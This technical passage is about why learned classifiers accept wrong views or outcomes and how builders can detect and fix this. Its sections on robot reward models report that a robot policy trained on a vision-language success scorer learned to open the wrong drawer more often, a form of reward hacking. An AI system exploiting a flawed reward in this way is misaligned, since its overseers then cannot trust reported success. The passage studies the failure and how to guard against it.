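In 2026, the assembly robots of Johannsmeier and Narang used a separate success classifier for each task. The builders trained each classifier on about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive examples from the operator before the robot started to practise. They then froze it, so unlike VICE it did not learn from the robot's later mistakes. For inserting a memory module into a computer, the near misses among the negative examples included contact with the wrong slot.

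The trained robots succeeded in 98% to 100% of test attempts, so this approach can work well. But the robots also learned from 20 demonstrations per task and from the corrections of an operator, who took over whenever a robot lost alignment or behaved unsafely. The results therefore don't show how the classifier would have performed without supervision.

The negative examples cover the mistakes that the operator thought of or happened to make. They may not include images of a part that has slipped out of the gripper, a cable in front of the camera or a peg held the wrong way round. The classifier may still reject such images, but its training data doesn't guarantee that it will.

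Starting from a narrow range of poses doesn't prevent unusual views either, because the robot can turn at up to 0.2 radians per second. A peg-insertion attempt lasts up to 15 seconds, long enough to turn 3 radians, or about 172 degrees. Physical obstacles, the demonstrations and the operator all make such a turn unlikely, but a robot practising alone could reach views that its operator never recorded.

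Builders could look for these gaps by letting the partly trained robot practise and then checking the attempts its classifier scored highest, much as Singh and colleagues did with queries. They would find the false positives that this robot can reach.

### The wrong drawer

When a classifier serves only one task, its builders can photograph likely mistakes. This is harder for a general-purpose reward model, which takes a recording and a written instruction and has to judge tasks and scenes its developers never saw.

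*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the success classifier Robometer on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above was already partly open. Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt, and the simulator recorded which drawer had moved.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well Robometer separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On attempts by the policy the robot had before this training, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When the only failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

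Luo and colleagues then trained the robot on Robometer's score. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points on average, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's record of success, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings rose by 1.6, an increase within the margin of error. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased both outcomes.

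A developer could easily miss this problem, since the reward model appeared accurate and the robot succeeded more often after training.

### How the average hides the error

The overall AUROC is a weighted average:

overall = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer openings) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer, so λ was 14.1 / 82.8, or about 0.17. Most of the remaining failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Solving the equation gives an AUROC of about 0.91 against them:

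0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. Multi-SPARC's good average calibration could likewise hide its errors on displays.

A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. The training recipe published with Robometer ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of recordings, 89% of wrong-drawer openings passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

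### Predicting which errors will grow

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The objective is then

average reward − β × (distance from the original policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

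When training changes the policy only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer opening can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer openings should therefore become more common along with successes, even though successes score slightly higher.

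The averages imply a score of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type, a β of 0.5 would give:

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier e^(score/0.5) | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

The measured shares after training were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer openings. The β in this table is only illustrative, so the close match does not test the theory.

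Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed with stacking the right one rather than with every kind of failure. Before training, they predicted the results for three arrangements. In the one where they expected the error to grow, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

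The predictions held in all nine studies across both tasks, and the researchers had made them in advance for seven of the studies. To use the rule, a developer records attempts by the original policy, labels each one by outcome and compares the average score for each outcome. This took 120 to 512 recordings, while a single training run used 5,040 attempts. But the developer has to know which types of failure to label, because if all failures are grouped together, their low average can hide the wrong-drawer openings again.

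If attempts on the wrong object receive the highest scores, strong optimisation can eventually replace successes with them. The success rate fell this way in some of the experiments that allowed the policy less freedom to change.

### The physical robot and the repair

Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm without further training. They then tested a fix in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, so the attempt received a low score. The average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts.

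The table compares the policies. Each percentage for the physical robot comes from 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
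| Robometer with repaired images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the physical robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer openings. The estimated difference compared with training on the simulator's record was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The success rates of the trained policies were too close to tell apart.

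Rendering the images again without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The repair works without anyone labeling attempts, but it requires a simulator that can move objects back. It also can't correct some kinds of false positives. If a robot has to face the front of a cabinet but drives to the back, only the robot has moved, so the repaired image would be the same as the original.

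### Were missing negatives the cause?

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It detected that a drawer had opened but not whether it was the requested one. They suggest training it on hard negatives, examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Swapping instructions, as Żołna and colleagues did, is an easy way to make similar examples.

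The experiments don't show that a lack of such negatives caused the error, because none of them retrained Robometer with more of them. Vision-language models are also known to be weak at spatial reasoning, and Robometer may have had trouble linking "middle drawer" to the right part of the image. More negatives might correct that, or the model might need a different design or sharper input.

The closest evidence comes from a separate classifier that the researchers trained for the drawer task on the simulator's labels. It gave wrong-drawer openings below-average scores, and robots trained on it succeeded more often but did not open the wrong drawer more often. Correctly labelled failures may explain the difference from Robometer, but this classifier was also built for a single task, while Robometer has to score many. A cleaner test would retrain Robometer twice, once with added wrong-object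 attempts and once, as a control, with the same number of other failures.

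## Remedies compared

Builders can keep a system from choosing the wrong view in four ways. They can photograph a wider range of negative examples, make negative examples from other images, narrow the range of views the system chooses from, or let it return no answer. Each remedy addresses only some causes of the error.

### Photographing more kinds of negative

If the training set lacks back views, the builders can photograph the cabinet every 10 degrees around a full circle, which takes 36 photographs. The blind spot in the worked example is about 29 degrees wide, so at least two of these photographs would fall inside it. If the 36 photographs were taken from random directions instead, there would be a 95% chance that at least one fell inside it.

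Developers can then look for the remaining errors by hard-negative mining. Canévet and Fleuret (2014) describe the usual procedure for object detectors. A first classifier scans many scenes that don't contain the object, and the regions it confidently mistakes for the object become hard negatives. Developers add these to the training set and train a second classifier. They can repeat the process until a round turns up few new errors.

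Because the scenes don't contain the object, every image the classifier accepts is an error, and nobody has to label it. A robot that records its own position has a similar advantage, since any photograph it takes from more than 20 degrees off the front is a negative. If it takes 1,000 photographs spread evenly around the cabinet, the example's classifier accepts about 167, and about 80 of those show the back. VICE and active queries gather such errors while a robot is still learning.

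Mining can't find negative examples that are missing from the pool of images it searches. Within 40 degrees of the front, the example's classifier gives every near miss a confidence of 0.03 or less, so a search there finds no errors. The builders might conclude that training was complete. They could also mine the near misses the classifier is least certain about, at about 20 degrees, and retrain on them. That would sharpen the boundary between 10 and 20 degrees, but the loss would still contain no term for the back.

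*Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* describes the reverse problem in a search engine for people. The 2020 paper reports that random negatives usually had a different name from the right person, so the model learned to match names but made poor use of the social connections that could have distinguished people with the same name. Training only on hard negatives made the model rely more on cues other than text, but it became worse at matching text, which those negatives didn't require. Overall, it did no better than a model trained on random negatives.

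### Dividing a fixed budget

The Facebook team got better results by mixing easy and hard negatives. Recall kept improving as they added easy negatives, up to about 100 for every hard one. Hard negatives worked better when taken from positions 101 to 500 in the model's ranking than from the top. A more recent system for ranking posts, described in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), also combines randomly drawn negatives with posts that a member saw and ignored.

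The ratio of 100 to 1 is a poor guide for a camera, because nearly everything in a search index is an easy negative, whereas a robot near a cabinet may see many near misses. The advice to avoid the hardest examples can also do harm here. *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024), a review, explains that the hardest negatives slowed training in a well-known face recognition system, and that its developers switched to "semi-hard" ones, which are difficult but still less similar to the reference image than the positive is. In the cabinet example, the back scores 0.993 and a front view at 10 degrees scores 0.97, so a rule that skips negatives scoring above the positive would skip the back in that comparison. The builders should look at the highest-scoring negatives before discarding them, because some may be mislabeled and others may be the errors they are looking for.

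The classifier's errors are a better guide to the split between back views and near misses. Before any back views are added, adding one would change the classifier's constant at least 33 times as much as adding one near miss, because the error is 0.993 for the back view and at most 0.03 for the near miss. After the repair in the worked example, the back view scores 0.002 and the 20-degree view scores 0.02, so near misses again have the larger effect.

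With 3,000 negatives to collect, the builders might therefore take 1,000 near misses, spread another 1,000 over all the directions beyond 40 degrees, and save the last 1,000 until they see where the first classifier fails. About 100 of the first 2,000, or 5%, would fall in the blind spot. That seems a sensible order of magnitude, since roughly 3% of the training examples in MegaPose and 10% in Multi-SPARC show the object from behind. None of these figures comes from an experiment that varied the split, so the builders would still have to test theirs.

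This remedy takes time, and the builders have to cover every direction the robot might look from. It fails when the cabinet's front and back look identical, because mining then returns the back in every round.

### Outlier exposure

Unrelated images are much easier to collect than new photographs of the cabinet. Outlier exposure works like Hein and colleagues' training on noise, but uses a large collection of these images, called outliers, instead of noise. The penalty is a cross-entropy loss whose target gives every class equal probability. With two classes, that target would be 0.5, the usual threshold, so for a yes-or-no question it makes more sense to label the outliers "no".

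In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers trained with and without outliers on images from unfamiliar but similar categories. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. Their variant softens the classifier's current predictions and uses them as targets, so a school bus may remain closer to "truck" than to "cat".

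| Familiar images | No outliers | Outlier exposure | Softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |

The large gains on the two CIFAR collections may be partly due to the choice of outliers. The outliers and one of the sets of unfamiliar test images both came from Tiny ImageNet, although their categories didn't overlap. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers were photographs from 800 other ImageNet categories, the classifier still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Even so, outlier exposure is strong compared with other methods. *RankOOD* (2025), which introduces a detector that needs no outliers, reports that only outlier exposure beat it on similar categories.

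Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that results depend heavily on which outliers a developer picks. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for anything else, and filled that class with cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups. In a separate test, outlier exposure lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, apparently because the training had lowered its confidence on too many images.

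Photographs of streets or animals resemble the cabinet's back about as little as cups resemble hamsters. In the two-cue example, an outlier matters only if its outline cue is close to 1, because the classifier already rejects the others. Outliers that it accepts would push it towards other cues, but not necessarily towards the one that separates this cabinet's front from its back.

### Rotated copies as negatives

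Some developers have no negative examples at all. Their task is one-class recognition, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines as learning from examples of a single class and then recognising anything that doesn't belong to it. An ordinary classifier trained on those examples could reach a loss of zero by answering "yes" to every image.

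A common remedy for missing negative examples is to rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train a network to predict the rotation. To do this, the network has to learn what the object normally looks like. It then tends to be less certain about the rotation of an unfamiliar object, and the method uses that uncertainty as a warning. Other methods use the rotated copies directly as negative examples.

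In *Rotation Has Two Sides*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested when this works on CIFAR-10, treating each of the ten classes in turn as the normal one. The more accurately a network predicted rotations, the better it recognised outsiders, with a correlation above 0.9. This held across the ten classes and within each class as training went on.

Cars and horses nearly always appear upright in photographs, while a plane against the sky can look normal at any angle. The researchers hand-labeled the images that still looked normal after being rotated. These made up 0.9% of the cars and 2.5% of the horses, but 15.3% of the planes and 18.5% of the cats. An earlier method based on predicting rotations had an AUROC of 0.94 on cars and 0.95 on horses, compared with 0.78 on planes and 0.81 on cats.

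The classes differ in other ways too, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause. But Wang and colleagues also relabelled rotated copies as normal when their model scored them at least as highly as the originals. With a stronger method that treats rotated copies as outliers, this relabelling raised the average AUROC only from 0.943 to 0.948. But on the planes without a clear upright position, it raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.842, so mislabelled copies were evidently part of the problem.

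Using turned copies of a photograph as negatives lowers a classifier's confidence on symmetric objects. Suppose each photograph is a positive and its copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees are negatives. A plain square panel looks the same in all four images, so only a quarter of the identical images are labeled "yes", and the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.25. A plain rectangular panel looks the same only after the half turn, so the loss is lowest at 0.5. Builders can avoid this by removing turns that leave the object unchanged before training, or by labeling those copies "yes".

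Rotating a photograph of the cabinet's front by 180 degrees turns the front upside down but doesn't show the back. A rendering from a 3D model can show the back, provided the model includes the detail that distinguishes the two sides. Flipped pairs, which supplied extra negatives for buildings, would be useless for a cabinet whose front is its own mirror image.

Artificial negatives may also differ from real ones in ways that make them unhelpful. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) compared real and computer-written wrong answers for training text search, scoring ranking quality from 0 to 100. On one set of questions, the score was 77.2 with real hard negatives, 0.02 with generated ones, and 74.3 with a simple mixture. The mixture was also worse than real negatives alone on two of the other three sets. Text is very different from photographs of cabinets, but the grey backgrounds in Alcorn and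 colleagues' renderings may have caused a similar problem. Testing artificial negatives therefore requires real photographs of the back.

### Limiting the search range

If the system has information about direction from another source, it doesn't need to compare opposite views. A fixed camera mounting, a compass, the previous video frame or a second sensor can each rule out at least half of the possible directions.

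*Visual Cross-View Metric Localization with Dense Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests how many errors a rough heading can prevent. Its network locates a camera by matching a street panorama to a satellite image. The estimated position remained stable when the panorama's heading was off by up to 20 degrees. The researchers then withheld the heading and had the network score 16 directions, without retraining it for this task. It picked the right direction 50% of the time in areas it had trained on and 37% in new areas. Most of the errors were exactly 180 degrees, so the network reversed at least a quarter of the panoramas. A rough heading would have prevented all of those reversals.

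Streets often look alike in both directions, and training probably included few wrong headings as negatives. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the confusion between opposite views, but limiting the range of possible headings counters both. A narrower range also helps with small errors. *Weakly-supervised Camera Localization by Ground-to-satellite Image Registration* (2024) widened the range from 20 to 80 degrees, and every method tested placed fewer images within 1 degree of the true heading.

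Limiting the views the classifier has to distinguish makes the result depend on the source of that limit being correct. The limit can become wrong if someone bumps the camera or turns the cabinet round. Sensors can also be wrong. According to *RigidAnchor* (2026), nearby structures disturb a magnetometer, the sensor in an electronic compass, and a heading calculated from motion sensors drifts without bound.

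Object trackers follow a car from one laser scan to the next by combining each new detection with the car's earlier track. If the two headings are opposite, one must be wrong, because a car can't turn round in the tenth of a second between scans. Averaging them would leave the car pointing across the road. A tracker can instead turn one heading to match the other, and much can depend on which one it turns. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) turns the track by 180 degrees to match the detection, while the one in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) turns the detection to match the track.

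Suppose the detector reverses a car's heading in 5% of scans, independently each time. If the tracker always follows the new detection, every car faces backwards in about 5% of scans and recovers in the next one. If it always follows the track, 95% of cars keep the right heading, but a car whose first detection was reversed stays reversed permanently. The average error is 5% in both cases. A majority vote over the first five scans would cut it to about 0.1%. But a parked car looks much the same in every scan, so the detector may well repeat its mistake, and voting would help little.

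### A limit that is wrong 2% of the time

In the worked example, a search round the whole cabinet picks the back about 27% of the time. Now suppose a compass restricts the search to 90 degrees on either side of where it places the front. In 98% of cases the compass is right and the search finds the front. In the other 2% it is off by a half turn, so the range contains the back and excludes the front. The search then picks the back every time:

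error = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%

This is far better than 27%. But after the builders have added back views and retrained, the full search is almost never wrong, and the same compass would raise the error rate to 2%. Limiting the search this way lowers the error rate only if the limit fails less often than the full search does.

The two remedies work better together, with a confidence threshold. When the compass fails, the original classifier finds a back view with a confidence of 0.993, so the error is not apparent. The retrained classifier finds no view that scores above about 0.002. When no view reaches the threshold, the system can treat the compass-based limit as wrong and search the full circle. The 2% of cases in which the compass fails then take some extra time but cause hardly any errors.

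The width of the range matters too. A range of 90 degrees on either side starts to include back views that the original classifier accepts once the compass is off by about 76 degrees, compared with about 106 degrees for a range of 60 degrees on either side. Between 76 and 106 degrees of compass error, the narrower range contains no view that the classifier accepts, so the failure is visible even without retraining.

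Where the errors occur also matters. The 2% error rate amounts to 200 errors over 10,000 searches. If these are scattered, a second attempt will usually succeed, but if they all happen next to one steel shelf, the robot will fail there every time.

### Declining to answer

A system can also compare each new image with its training images and leave it unclassified if it is too different from them. The robot might then move and take another picture, or call an operator.

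The simplest detectors treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, so they fail in a blind spot, where confidence is high by definition. For the cabinet classifier, a confidence threshold of about 0.974 accepts 95% of true front views. With that threshold, the classifier would reject a front view at 10 degrees but accept every view within about 7 degrees of directly behind.

Other detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. In principle, this could detect the back, because the faint cue is −0.2 there and never below 0.153 in the training set. But detectors usually use the features the classifier has learned, which may include little about details it didn't need.

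Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A classifier could mistake a cabinet's back for its front for the same reason, since both have the same outline and doors.

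Even when the network has learned the necessary features, the detector has to give them enough weight. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the most useful features, which raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Features selected for one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse on others. The method also requires unfamiliar images, and a developer who already has pictures of the back can use them as negatives instead.

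*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes an accident that illustrates the same point. A test with scanned documents treated memos as unfamiliar, although the training images included memos. The detector, which relied on distance from the training images, had an AUROC of 0.326, so it usually rated memos as more normal than new examples of the familiar documents. A classifier trained with the correct labels separated the two groups perfectly, so the features contained the difference.

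### How well detectors work on similar inputs

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely with the images. *DUO* (2026), which uses an image-generating network as a detector, reached an average AUROC of 0.835 on similar categories, the best in its comparison. It scored 0.876 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, but only 0.657 with the roles reversed. *ClusterMine* (2025), which uses a model trained on images and text, scored 0.86 on a hard set of categories close to ImageNet's and 0.96 on an easier one. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), nine standard detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.67 at detecting unfamiliar dishes after training on other food.

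A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combined 21 detectors with 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly. No detector was best for every version.

These tests use objects from new categories. None measures how often a detector flags the back of a familiar object, which might be harder to detect because much of the picture is the same.

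Detectors also refuse some familiar views. With outlier exposure on ImageNet-200, 52.6% of unfamiliar images passed. If 50 of a robot's 1,000 views were unfamiliar, a detector with that pass rate would stop about 24 of them and let 26 through. It would also refuse 5% of the 950 familiar views, or about 48, so about two thirds of its refusals would be false alarms.

A system that searches among candidates can instead reject the result whenever two very different candidates have similar scores. *Cross-View Visual Geo-Localization for Outdoor Augmented Reality* (2023) describes a navigation system that estimates its heading from satellite images. For a few frames in one sequence, the estimate was off by about 180 degrees. The system calculates a confidence score from a ratio test, which compares the best match with competing matches, and doesn't apply the correction when the estimate looks unreliable.

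For the cabinet, the builders could have the system answer only when the best view's logit is at least 2 higher than its opposite's. With the original classifier and the same noise as before, wrong answers would fall from 27% of searches to 2%. But the system would give no answer about three-quarters of the time, and about one in eleven of its remaining answers would still be wrong. With the retrained classifier, where the front leads by 12, the rule would almost never block an answer. The rule is most useful for flagging the occasional object for which a generally good classifier gives opposite views similar scores.

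### Sweeping the viewing angle

The builders can test any of the remedies in the same way. They photograph the cabinet from a fixed distance at regular steps through 360 degrees and plot the classifier's confidence against the angle. A good classifier for the front gives one peak, while the example's classifier gives a second peak, almost as high, at 180 degrees.

The camera has to move in steps narrower than the blind spots the builders want to find. The example's classifier goes wrong at 170, 180 and 190 degrees. Testing every 10 degrees catches these errors, but testing every 40 degrees misses them because the camera goes straight from 160 to 200.

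The builders should report errors for each range of angles. The classifier is wrong on every view from 170 to 190 degrees, but its overall accuracy is still 92% because those views make up only three of the 36 photographs. Good results on other tests don't rule out this kind of failure. Abbas and Deny found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs and on film of everyday objects could still do much worse on unusual poses, except for some that had trained on very large collections. The result also depends on which views the builders test, as it did for Alcorn and colleagues.

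One photograph per angle isn't enough to estimate an error rate. If the builders take 30 at each angle, under different lighting, and find no errors at one angle, the true error rate there could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. They could take more photographs near any second peak and fewer elsewhere. If the robot also looks from above or below, they need a sweep at each height, because coverage around one axis may not carry over to another.

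The plot needs small changes for the different remedies:

- After adding or making negatives, the second peak should disappear in photographs that played no part in training, preferably of other cabinets as well.
- For a limited search range, the builders should plot the angle the system chose against the true angle, and repeat the sweep with the compass or other source deliberately set wrong.
- For a system that can refuse, they should plot the share of refusals at each angle. If it refuses as many front views as back views, the detector isn't responding to the difference between them.

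A second peak shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The builders need the checks on the loss, the training images, the input and human performance to find it. The table matches each cause with a remedy.

| Cause of the error | Remedy to try first | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| The training set has no views from behind | Photographs from all directions, followed by hard-negative mining | More near misses, unrelated outliers |
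| The distinguishing detail is too faint in the input | Sharper images; until then, a limited range or refusal when opposite views score alike | More back views of the same quality |
| Both sides look identical, but only one is right | A limited range based on another source of information | Any negatives, any detector that uses the same image |
| Both sides look identical, and either is right | Labels that accept both | Back views or rotated copies labelled "no" |
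| The loss doesn't penalise reversals | A direction classifier, or a loss that covers the full circle | More training images of any kind |
| The robot meets views that nobody foresaw | Refusal, with mining of the images recorded in use | A larger test set from the original recording sessions |
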